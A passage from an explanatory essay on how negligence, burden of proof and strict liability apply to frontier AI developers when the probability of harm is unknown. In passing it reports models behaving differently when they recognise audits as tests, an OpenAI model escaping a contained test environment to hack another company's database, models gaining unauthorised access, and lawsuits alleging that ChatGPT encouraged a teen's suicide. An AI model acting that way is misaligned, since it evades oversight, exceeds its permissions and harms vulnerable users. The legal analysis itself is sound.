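# How legal duties are discharged when the probability of harm cannot be estimated

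## What a legal duty requires when the odds of harm are unknown

A duty of care is a legal obligation to guard other people against harm. A person discharges the duty by doing what the law requires, and is then not in breach even if harm follows. With familiar dangers, such as driving or storing petrol, experience shows roughly how often things go wrong and which precautions are worth taking. A new drug or chemical has no such record, so judges and legislators have often had to decide what its maker owed to the people it might injure, and they have reached several different answers. The same problem now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because neither they nor their critics can say how likely such a model is to cause a catastrophe.

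### Duty, breach and cause

The usual starting point is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In American law, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty, that the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care (the level of precaution against which a court judges conduct), that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was real. The duty is seldom hard to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that companies owe it by default to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract or a special statute. AI developers therefore already owe this duty, and the disputes are about breach and causation.

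The sinking of the barge Anna C off Manhattan in January 1944 shows how these parts fit together. She was loaded with flour and lay at a pier with five other barges moored outside her. Two men from a tug readjusted her lines, the lines gave way, and all six barges drifted off until a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the Anna C's hull. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later.

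In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, assessed the collision damage and the sinking separately. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the bargee could not have prevented the collision, because the men at the lines would have ignored his protests. The bargee's absence therefore had not caused that damage, and the barge's owner could recover it in full. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for the pumps, so if leaving the barge unattended was careless, the owner could recover only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking.

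### The Hand formula

To decide whether it was careless, Hand went back through a century of rulings on absent bargees. He found no general rule in them and thought there could be none, because the owner's duty varied with three things: the probability (P) that the barge would break away, the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner would be liable if

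B < P × L

The Hand formula requires a precaution whenever its burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss.

Hand put no figures into his formula. He considered the short January days, the wartime activity in the harbour and the bargee's need to go ashore now and then. He ruled narrowly that, in those conditions, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being absent.

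Two years later Hand nearly disowned the equation. In the Second Circuit case *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), a truck driver had skidded on an icy Vermont road and injured a passenger. Hand wrote that the burden of taking care is the only one of the three quantities that can ever be estimated numerically, and often even that cannot. Probability might in theory come from statistics, "if any statistics were available, they never are". He called such equations illusory, and useful at most for directing attention to whichever factor might decide the case. *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, by the legal scholar Richard Wright (2003), reviewed Hand's five decades as a federal judge and found eleven opinions, dated 1938 to 1949, that mention the test, but none that resolves a negligence question by applying it. Other judges rarely use it either. According to Wright, they consider the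 rights of the people involved and who is endangering whom for whose benefit.

So the formula is a poor description of what courts do, but its elements remain in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The *Restatement*, excerpted in H2O's open casebook *Breach of Duty*, lists three primary factors in reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. Likelihood is therefore still a factor even when no one multiplies it by severity.

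Sometimes a very rough estimate of the probability of harm is enough. In a case before the Second Circuit (1937), the owner of a vessel, the Sells, could have moved her to another berth for an insignificant sum, while the damage if she broke loose would be far greater. A "slight probability" was therefore enough to make the owner liable. The court added that a month without mishap at the old berth did not by itself measure the danger. This reasoning works well when the precaution is nearly free, but it helps much less when the precaution is expensive and informed people's estimates of the odds differ by a factor of a thousand.

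### Risk and uncertainty

The standard vocabulary for this difficulty comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) used "risk" for dangers whose probability people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. Measuring a probability requires a group of similar cases to count. Barges in New York harbour form such a group, so someone could have worked out how often they broke loose, but an event with no close precedent has no comparable cases. When no probability can be defended, or only a very wide range can, economists speak of ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty. A plainer name is unquantifiable risk.

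Knight acknowledged that a person facing a single decision will usually turn a hunch into odds and act on them, and that it makes no practical difference to that person whether anyone measured the odds. It matters a great deal to a judge, who, to find a breach, has to tell the defendant that it should have acted on some probability. If nobody measured that probability, the defendant can fairly ask why it should have adopted somebody else's hunch.

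Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on a precaution that would eliminate the risk of a $200 billion harm. The precaution would break even if the probability of harm were 1 in 4,000 ($50 million divided by $200 billion). Suppose also that experts' estimates of that probability range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

| Probability of the harm | Expected loss | Does the formula require the precaution? |
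|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 million | No |
| 1 in 4,000 | $50 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | Yes |

Both verdicts follow from the same formula and the same facts. Averaging the experts' estimates does not settle the matter, because the result depends on which average the court uses. If a third expert puts the danger at 1 in 10,000, the mean of the three estimates is about 1 in 300. The expected loss is then about $670 million, and the developer must spend the money. If the court uses the median, the expected loss is $20 million, and the developer need not. *Carroll Towing* gives no rule for choosing between the two averages. The example is also simpler than real cases, since it fixes the size of the loss and assumes that the precaution works perfectly. A precaution that removed only half the danger would have a break-even point of 1 in 2,000. Economists have modeled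 how liability affects firms under this kind of ambiguity, but a judge must still decide the case for one side.

### Who loses when nobody knows

Courts deal with unanswered questions through the burden of proof, which has two parts. The burden of production requires a party to bring enough evidence on a point to give a rational basis for a finding. A claimant who fails to meet it can lose before the jury considers the matter. This happened at trial to the passenger in *Moisan*, where the judge saw too little evidence of gross negligence and directed a verdict for the driver. The burden of persuasion decides who loses when both sides have brought evidence and it balances. The Black's Law Dictionary definition reprinted in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* extends the idea to questions whose answer is "simply too difficult to find".

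The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows that the burden of persuasion can decide a case. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the education plan a Maryland school district offered him. An administrative judge thought the evidence was close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then restored the ordinary rule that the side seeking relief carries the burden. It said that very few cases end in a true tie. That is probably right for schooling disputes, but it is less reassuring where experts' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

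In the $50 million example, the usual civil standard would require a claimant to persuade the court that the probability of catastrophe more likely than not exceeded 1 in 4,000, not that the catastrophe itself was likely. A careful judge with those three estimates might be unable to tell whether the probability exceeded that figure. The claimant would then lose, and the developer would escape liability even though nobody had shown that it took enough care.

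### Three gaps in knowledge

In the example, the only thing people don't know is how likely a known harm is. They may also not know what kinds of harm are possible, and after an accident they may be unable to tell whether the conduct caused the harm.

Each gap affects a different part of a negligence claim. When the likelihood of harm is unknown, breach is hard to judge. When the kinds of harm are unknown, foreseeability becomes an issue, because courts typically refuse compensation for injuries that the defendant could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept nebulous and think it unclear how judges will apply it to AI. The Hand formula also cannot be applied to a harm nobody has imagined, because neither its probability (P) nor its magnitude (L) can be estimated. When the cause is unknown, the claim fails even if the defendant was plainly careless. A rule that addresses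 one gap may not address the others, so removing the need to prove breach does not help a victim who cannot prove causation.

The best evidence on the likelihood of harm from frontier AI comes from developers' own documents, which mostly grade danger in words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card, a report on tests and hazards, with each release. In April 2026 it rated the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" where the body gave "very low". By September the rating had risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated as "low" the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its makers did not intend. The company attributed the higher rating to its own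 increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the longer analysis behind that rating, builds its argument from similar grades. It rates severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour "very unlikely" based on four supporting claims, two graded "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four independent lines of evidence could well justify that rating, but there is no rule for combining verbal grades, so an outsider cannot check whether they do. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, also expresses its judgment in words. It was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

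A company that gives only a verbal rating may still have a number, since it has an obvious reason not to publish a probability that a claimant's lawyer could multiply by a loss. But there is separate evidence that developers' tests are unreliable measures of risk. Developers estimate how often a model misbehaves mainly by testing it, and the estimate holds in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way when it treats the situation as a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws attention to Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states judged that in 43% of audit transcripts it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. For three earlier models the figures were 36%, 35% and 32%. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no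 estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

The kinds of harm AI models could cause are uncertain because the limits of their abilities are uncertain. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but did not get one. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend and probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) want to borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, but they concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear compared with nuclear risks. However, researchers and the companies themselves have warned for years about some dangers, including misuse by criminals,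 and van der Merwe and colleagues expect those warnings to help claimants show that such misuse was foreseeable.

Causation may be the most difficult of the three in everyday cases. For example, a thief might use an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Other firms may also come between the developer and the theft, having modified the model or carried the traffic. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists incident investigation among the kinds of oversight that could degrade.

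Lawmakers face a version of the judge's problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is meant to ease the dilemma by drawing out more evidence. According to the report, models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, dangers that were once hypothetical. As such incidents accumulate, they begin to form the group of similar cases that Knight thought was needed to measure a probability, at least for ordinary hacking. There is still no such group for a catastrophe that has never happened.

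Courts and legislators have six main answers to ignorance of this kind, and the answers differ over who should pay for it:

- Under negligence, a developer discharges its duty by taking reasonable care, and a judge or jury decides what was reasonable without needing a probability.
- Strict liability makes whoever causes the harm pay for it, however careful they were.
- Product liability makes producers and sellers answer for defective products, though some versions include a development-risk defence for defects that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover.
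- A precautionary duty, familiar from environmental law, requires action against a plausible and serious danger before scientists have proved it.
- A reversed burden of proof leaves the doubt with the developer, which loses if it cannot show that it met its duty.
- A safe harbour protects a developer that follows specified practices from some or all liability.

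## The case for reasonable care: negligence without a probability

The best argument for relying on negligence to govern frontier AI developers is that judges have long decided negligence cases without a probability of harm. They ask what precaution the defendant could have taken, what it would have cost and how grave the injury could be. A series of cases, mostly English and from the 1950s and 1960s, shows how much judges can decide by asking these questions and where the questions are not enough.

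### Small risks and cheap precautions

In August 1947 a batsman at a cricket ground in Manchester hit a ball over the fence, and it struck Bessie Stone as she stood in the road outside her house, about a hundred yards away. The top of the fence was 17 feet above the pitch. Witnesses thought about six balls had reached the road in some thirty years, and none had hurt anyone.

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951) the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled for the cricket club. The accident was foreseeable, since balls had come over before, but Lord Reid thought that was not enough to make the club liable. He reasoned that everyone creates small risks all the time, and that a careful person tries not to create a substantial one. In judging whether the risk was substantial, he considered how likely a ball was to hit someone and how serious the injury might be. He would not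 consider how hard the risk was to prevent, and said that if a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, cricket "should not be played there at all".

Reid returned to the subject in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council in London. The engineers of the Wagon Mound had carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour while the ship was taking on fuel. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire a couple of days later and damaged two ships. Furnace oil on water is very hard to light. The trial judge found that a ship's engineer would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances.

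The ship's operators still lost. Reid wrote that a reasonable person would neglect such a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it, and the engineers had none. Stopping the leak would have cost nothing, and letting the oil run was an offence and wasted fuel.

An earlier claim over the same fire had failed in 1961 because the judge found that nobody could have foreseen it. Reid explained the different outcome by pointing out that the 1961 claimant was the wharf's owner, whose own welders had been working above the oil. Proving that the danger was foreseeable would have shown the owner's carelessness too, which at the time would have defeated its claim. A court's finding on foreseeability therefore depends partly on what the parties have an interest in proving.

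Reid's two judgments give a cruder scheme than the Hand formula. Nobody may create a substantial risk, a small but real risk calls for any precaution without a serious drawback, and people may ignore a fanciful risk. Later judges have generally weighed the cost of precautions even when the risk is substantial, so the first rule is less strict than Reid made it sound. But a judge can apply the scheme using only verbal grades of risk, which are mostly what AI developers publish. A developer that omits a nearly free safeguard against a "very low" risk is in much the same position as the engineers in Sydney.

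The scheme is weakest for a tiny chance of an enormous loss. Reid allowed the gravity of an injury to help make a risk substantial, but he didn't say how grave an injury must be to offset a low likelihood. The court in *Bolton* also had something close to a statistic, six balls in thirty years, and nobody has a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe.

*Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951) shows that the gravity of a possible injury can be enough on its own to decide a case. Paris, a garage hand with only one good eye, was hammering at a bolt underneath a council vehicle when a chip of metal flew into that eye and blinded him. The council knew about his disability but had not given him goggles, and employers did not usually supply them for such work. The Court of Appeal thought the disability irrelevant because it did not make an accident more likely. The House of Lords disagreed by three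 votes to two. It held that an employer had to consider how serious an accident would be for the particular employee, and Paris would be blind if he lost his good eye.

By the same reasoning, a developer owes more care once it learns that its new model could help someone do far worse damage than the old one could, even if nobody can say whether misuse has become more likely.

### Industry custom

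The council in *Paris* lost even though it had done what other employers did. The leading American case on that point is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also by Learned Hand. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. The government had broadcast storm warnings by radio, and other tugs that heard them had taken shelter. The captains of these two tugs had only their personal receivers, which were not working.

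Tug owners did not yet generally supply radios. Hand held that this was no excuse, because a reliable set cost little and anyone with one could hear the warnings. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts decide what care requires. He also mentioned an easier ground, that there was no settled custom because some tugs had sets and others did not.

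Industry custom counts for more when a defendant falls short of it than when the defendant meets it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance with regulations is usually necessary but not sufficient. This asymmetry matters for frontier AI because so few companies set the customs. If one stops testing for dangerous capabilities to save time, the others come under pressure to do the same, and the lower standard soon becomes normal. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could still find all of them careless. But it would need evidence from outside the industry of what they should have done, and most of the people qualified to give it work for the companies.

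### What the defendant ought to have known

Hand could blame the tug owners because radio already existed, but in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) the danger became known only after the patients were injured. Two men were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a Chesterfield hospital on the same day in 1947. The hospital kept its spinal anaesthetic in glass ampoules stored in phenol, a disinfectant. The Court of Appeal accepted that phenol had seeped into the anaesthetic through cracks too fine to see.

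Nobody knew in 1947 that such an accident could happen. A textbook warned of it in 1951, and Lord Justice Denning said that a hospital which carried on in the same way after that would be negligent. But he said the court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles", and the men received no damages.

Other judgments prevent a company from protecting itself by learning as little as possible, which *Roe* alone would allow. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a factory worker had died of a cancer caused by years of contact with machine oil. The company's doctor knew of the danger but had not warned the workers or arranged regular examinations. The judge ruled that an employer may usually follow general practice, but where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to apply what it learns. An employer that knows more than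 most about a danger may have to take more precautions than general practice requires.

*Vacwell Engineering v BDH Chemicals* (1971) added a duty to look for hazards. BDH sold a chemical in glass ampoules with a label that warned of harmful vapour. The chemical also reacts violently with water, and an explosion killed a physicist who was washing the labels off ampoules in a sink. BDH's staff had consulted several modern reference books, none of which mentioned this hazard, but an article published in 1878 did. The judge held that BDH had been negligent in not searching the scientific literature properly.

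Both rulings set a demanding standard for a frontier developer. It knows more about its own model than anyone else does, and much of the research on the model's dangers is its own or only a few months old. It could not plead ignorance of a published method for getting round safeguards. It is less clear how far it must go to find dangers that nobody has published. *Vacwell* concerned a fact already in print, and searching a library costs much less than testing a general-purpose model for every dangerous thing it might do.

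### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Even a defendant that has done its research may be liable for an accident it could not have foreseen, because courts usually require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, the vapour exploded and he was severely burned. Anyone could see that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and the House of Lords held that this was enough, although nobody would have predicted the explosion.

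A year later the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on similar-looking facts. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) a cover slipped into a vat of molten liquid, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The factory could have foreseen a splash, but it could not have known that the cover would react chemically in the heat. The court refused to treat the eruption as a larger kind of splash. The two cases are difficult to reconcile, because both claimants should win if the category of harm is "burns" and both should lose if the category includes the mechanism.

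Lawyers will have the same argument about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe the danger in general terms and developers to describe the exact chain of events, which will nearly always be novel. In one of his examples, an agent that controls a home's appliances turns on the stove at night and starts a fire. A house fire is foreseeable, but it may be that no engineer could have predicted the agent's decision or can now explain it.

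Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from that obscurity, because they produced it. He attributes the opacity to "abstraction choices": developers pick designs that maximise accuracy and efficiency over ones that people could understand and predict, and then hand over control so that the agent can work alone. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability for AI, and the law-and-economics scholar Maarten Herbosch had already argued that a foreseeable category of harm should be enough. Abungu adds a reason why the developer, rather than the victim, should bear the doubt.

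His proposal covers personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents in the United States. He would have courts keep a state's law on foreseeability where it already favours claimants. Where judges examine the detailed facts to decide whether the developer owed the victim any duty, he would have them use broad categories instead, and accept as foreseeable that an agent may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the detailed facts later, when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the link to the injury was close enough, so that liability does not become unlimited.

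A judge can end a case at the duty stage, before any jury hears it. OpenAI is asking the court to do so in a Florida lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Under Abungu's rule for agents, a developer could not win at this stage merely by showing that nobody foresaw the particular crime.

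*Roe* is a good test of the argument about choices. Denning observed that if the anaesthetist had suspected invisible cracks, he would have dyed the phenol deep blue, and the leak would have shown. So the hospital too had used a method that hid the danger when it could have used one that revealed it. It still won, because it had no reason to use the dye. AI developers do have a reason to choose the more transparent option, since they know they cannot fully explain their models, and this makes Abungu's case stronger than the patients' was.

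He has a harder case if no legible design can do the same job. A hospital can dye its phenol and keep using it. But a company that could make its model understandable only by making it much less capable has to choose between selling an opaque model and selling a different, weaker product. His complaint is then that the company released the model at all.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Most scholars who write about AI liability want to replace negligence. The fullest reply is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan. He argues that the alternatives rest on assumptions about particular activities or goods, and that a general-purpose model does not fit them because it may be a chatbot in one place and an autonomous programmer in another. The duty to take reasonable care is not limited to particular activities or goods.

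Product liability, for example, generally depends on somebody having sold or distributed a product, but a model can do damage before then. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers asking a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escaping and damaging machines around the world. Something similar happened in July 2026, when, as Ramakrishnan recounts, an OpenAI model broke out of a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database. OpenAI had sold nothing to that company, but it would still owe a duty of reasonable care to businesses that its tests foreseeably endangered.

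The same goes for a company that uses a powerful model only internally, and for one that guards its model badly. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, often for free. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability would struggle with all of these cases, whereas a court applying negligence law can ask whether the company was careful enough.

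That does not guarantee that a claimant will win. When a criminal causes the harm, a judge has to decide whether the developer should be liable for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable, while other states have taken a different approach. AI developers could face similarly mixed outcomes.

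Ramakrishnan's other main argument is about benefits to people who never pay the developer. Suppose releasing a model that is very good at finding software flaws would earn a company $50 million, save strangers $500 million by helping them repair their systems, and help criminals do $100 million of damage. The public would be far better off, but a company that had to pay for all the damage would lose $50 million, so it would not release the model. A court applying negligence can count the $500 million and find the release reasonable, in which case the company owes nothing. The drawback is that the victims of the crimes then bear their own losses.

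English judges reasoned in this way in *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954). Firefighters were hurrying to free a woman trapped under a vehicle. The lorry built to carry their heavy jack was out, so they carried the jack on an ordinary lorry, where it slid and injured one of them. He lost his claim because the court held that saving a life justified the risk. Denning added that taking a risk for profit would be very different. An AI company's releases are usually meant both to benefit the public and to make a profit, so a court would have to decide how much credit to give the company for the public benefit when it was also racing its rivals.

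Ramakrishnan calls his defence qualified, and the largest qualification is that negligence law mostly covers physical injury and property damage. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the loss is only financial, so existing law would usually give the customer no remedy against the developer. The same is true of many purely emotional injuries. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to an AI agent's acts that would be torts or crimes if a person committed them. He would also ease the claimant's burden of proving carelessness after an obvious malfunction.

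### Whether the release itself can be careless

Weil's main objection to negligence, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that it does not reach harms that no known precaution would have prevented. No one has a reliable method for giving a highly capable model the aims its makers intend. A victim might prove that a model caused foreseeable harm and still be unable to name anything the developer should have done differently, short of not building or releasing the model. Weil argues that courts tend to look for a specific missing precaution and seldom ask whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity at all.

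Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be unreasonable. A model may work exactly as designed and still be too dangerous to release to everyone. The developer could have delayed the release, given the model to a few vetted customers or kept it inside the company.

Weil describes the usual pattern accurately. The claimants in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, *Paris* and *The T.J. Hooper* could each point to a cheap, definite precaution: closing a leak, providing goggles or carrying a radio. In *Roe* no one knew of any precaution to take, and the patients lost. The court did not consider whether the hospital should have given up spinal anaesthetics.

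In *Roe*, however, neither the danger nor the remedy was known. Frontier developers know of the danger and lack only the remedy, so their position is closer to that of the factory owners in *Latimer v AEC* (1953). A rainstorm had flooded the factory and left an oily film on the floor. The owners spread all the sawdust they had, but it did not cover everything, and a man on the night shift slipped and crushed his ankle. The trial judge thought the owners should have closed that part of the factory. The Court of Appeal reversed him, and the House of Lords upheld the reversal, though it accepted that closure could be required in a worse case. Lord Tucker asked whether the floor was so slippery that, with no further remedy possible, a prudent employer would have shut down rather than let people work, and he concluded on the evidence that it was not.

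That and Reid's remark about cricket settle the point of principle for Ramakrishnan, at least in English law: reasonable care can require stopping an activity. Latimer lost because he had no evidence that a prudent employer would have closed the factory, so a person harmed by an AI model would similarly need evidence that a prudent developer would have held it back.

Such evidence has begun to appear. Ramakrishnan notes that in April 2026 Anthropic delayed the public release of a model because it was so good at hacking. A claimant suing a rival that released a comparable model without restrictions could tell the jury that a leading company had faced the same choice and waited. The rival would point to the benefits of its release and to any other companies that had also gone ahead. If all the others had, the claimant would have to rely on *The T.J. Hooper*, but holding that an industry should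 have stopped is a much bigger step than condemning one for lacking a cheap radio. Ramakrishnan is right about what a court may do, but Weil is probably right about what most courts would do, except after a release so reckless that competitors had publicly refused to make it.

### Discharging the duty: *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known attempt to apply these rules to a frontier developer concerns a much more ordinary danger. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for negligence and product liability. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing, and that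 OpenAI had earlier removed a safeguard that cut off conversations of this kind.

If those allegations are true, Weil's difficulty does not arise, because the company had already used the precaution. *Paris* would also help the parents. The employer in that case had to take more care of a worker because it knew he had only one good eye, and the parents say OpenAI's own system had identified their son as being in danger.

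In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI pleads testing and safeguards and contests nearly every part of the claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than a hundred times, and that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, since he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also pleads, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that any harm came from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. Its public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), adds that the parents quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

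The hundred referrals are OpenAI's best evidence of care, but they could also hurt its case. A jury might see a safeguard that worked repeatedly, or a system that detected an emergency a hundred times and continued the conversation. Causation may be a stronger defence than unforeseeable use, which is hard to reconcile with the referrals because a company does not train a chatbot to respond to suicidal users unless it expects to have some.

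OpenAI has since added protections. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes parental controls, introduced in September 2025, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, where a safeguard that works in a short exchange may fail. But California's rules of evidence generally stop claimants from using later improvements to prove that earlier conduct was negligent. The reasoning is close to Denning's remark about spectacles, though the rules also aim to avoid punishing a company for making its product safer.

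The answer shows roughly what discharging this duty involves. A developer has to assemble its own record before anything goes wrong, showing which dangers it looked for, what it found, which safeguards it added or removed and why, and how it responded to reports of trouble. No official certifies in advance that the developer has been careful enough, so it is left to a jury to decide, years later, whether it acted reasonably. The record has to be relevant to the danger that materialised, so thorough tests for help with biological weapons would not support OpenAI's defence in this case.

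Other claimants dispute that the record is adequate. The families in several related lawsuits allege that OpenAI distributed ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing or guardrails. They asked for a single judge to manage the California cases together, partly because appeal courts have decided so little about chatbots that separate judges might contradict each other. The Raines opposed the request. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California granted it in *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), joining the Raines' case with eleven others and pausing them all until a coordination judge took over.

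The group of cases has kept growing. At a July hearing, the claimants' lawyers said that about two dozen lawsuits could soon become fifty or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the litigation could last for years. In October, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Similar cases against Character.AI, another chatbot company, ended in a settlement agreement in January 2026, after a judge refused to dismiss one of them but before any jury considered whether the company was careless. As of December 2026, *Raine* was still pending, and no court had ruled on whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

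## The case for strict liability: paying for harm however careful the firm was

If strict liability governed chatbots, the court in *Raine* would not have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The parents would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death, but OpenAI's tests and safeguards would be no defence. Common-law judges have imposed this kind of liability since the nineteenth century, but only for a short list of activities. Much of the argument about frontier AI is about whether it belongs on that list.

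### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts beneath the site and failed to seal them properly. In December 1860, when the reservoir was partly full, water burst down the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's neighbouring mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but he still had to pay for the damage. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned that anyone who collects something on his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords upheld that ruling in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), and Lord Cairns confined it to "non-natural" uses of land.

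English judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery had seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The tannery won because strict liability under the rule covers only kinds of damage that could reasonably have been foreseen, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen this kind at the time of the spills.

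American courts extended the idea from land to dangerous activities in general, with blasting as the standard example. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a judge deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous" weighs six factors:

- how high the risk of harm to people, land or belongings is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
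- how common the activity is
- whether the place is suitable for it
- whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers

The *Restatement (Third)* (2010) has a shorter test. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

A defendant whose activity qualifies as abnormally dangerous is strictly liable only for the type of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, causing mothers to kill their kittens. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because people consider blasting dangerous for its flying rock and shock waves, not because it frightens mink. If a court classed frontier models as abnormally dangerous because they can help with hacking or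 weapons, a developer could argue that harm from a wrong medical answer fell outside the rule.

### How courts confine the rule

The leading modern case, *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid*, began in January 1979, when American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, into a railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs. The trial court, the Northern District of Illinois (1987), recorded that 2,000 to 4,000 gallons spilled, about 3,000 people had to leave the area and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. It held that shipping the chemical was abnormally dangerous and that Cyanamid was strictly liable to the railroad that ran the yard.

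The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed that decision. Judge Richard Posner (1990) treated negligence as the normal rule and strict liability as a fallback for dangers that care cannot remove. In those cases, a company that must pay for harm however careful it was may move the activity elsewhere or do less of it. But the leak in Chicago seemed to result from carelessness with the tank car, since acrylonitrile does not corrode steel. Sending the chemical around every city would have meant longer journeys and possibly more accidents. Posner also held that "abnormally dangerous" describes an activity, not a substance, so the cargo's toxicity did not settle the matter. The case was sent back for the railroad to try to prove negligence.

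The opinion is now "standard teaching fare" (Sykes 2007). AI developers can cite it to argue that negligence is adequate to deal with any accident that can be traced to a missing safeguard.

### Betting on one's own estimate

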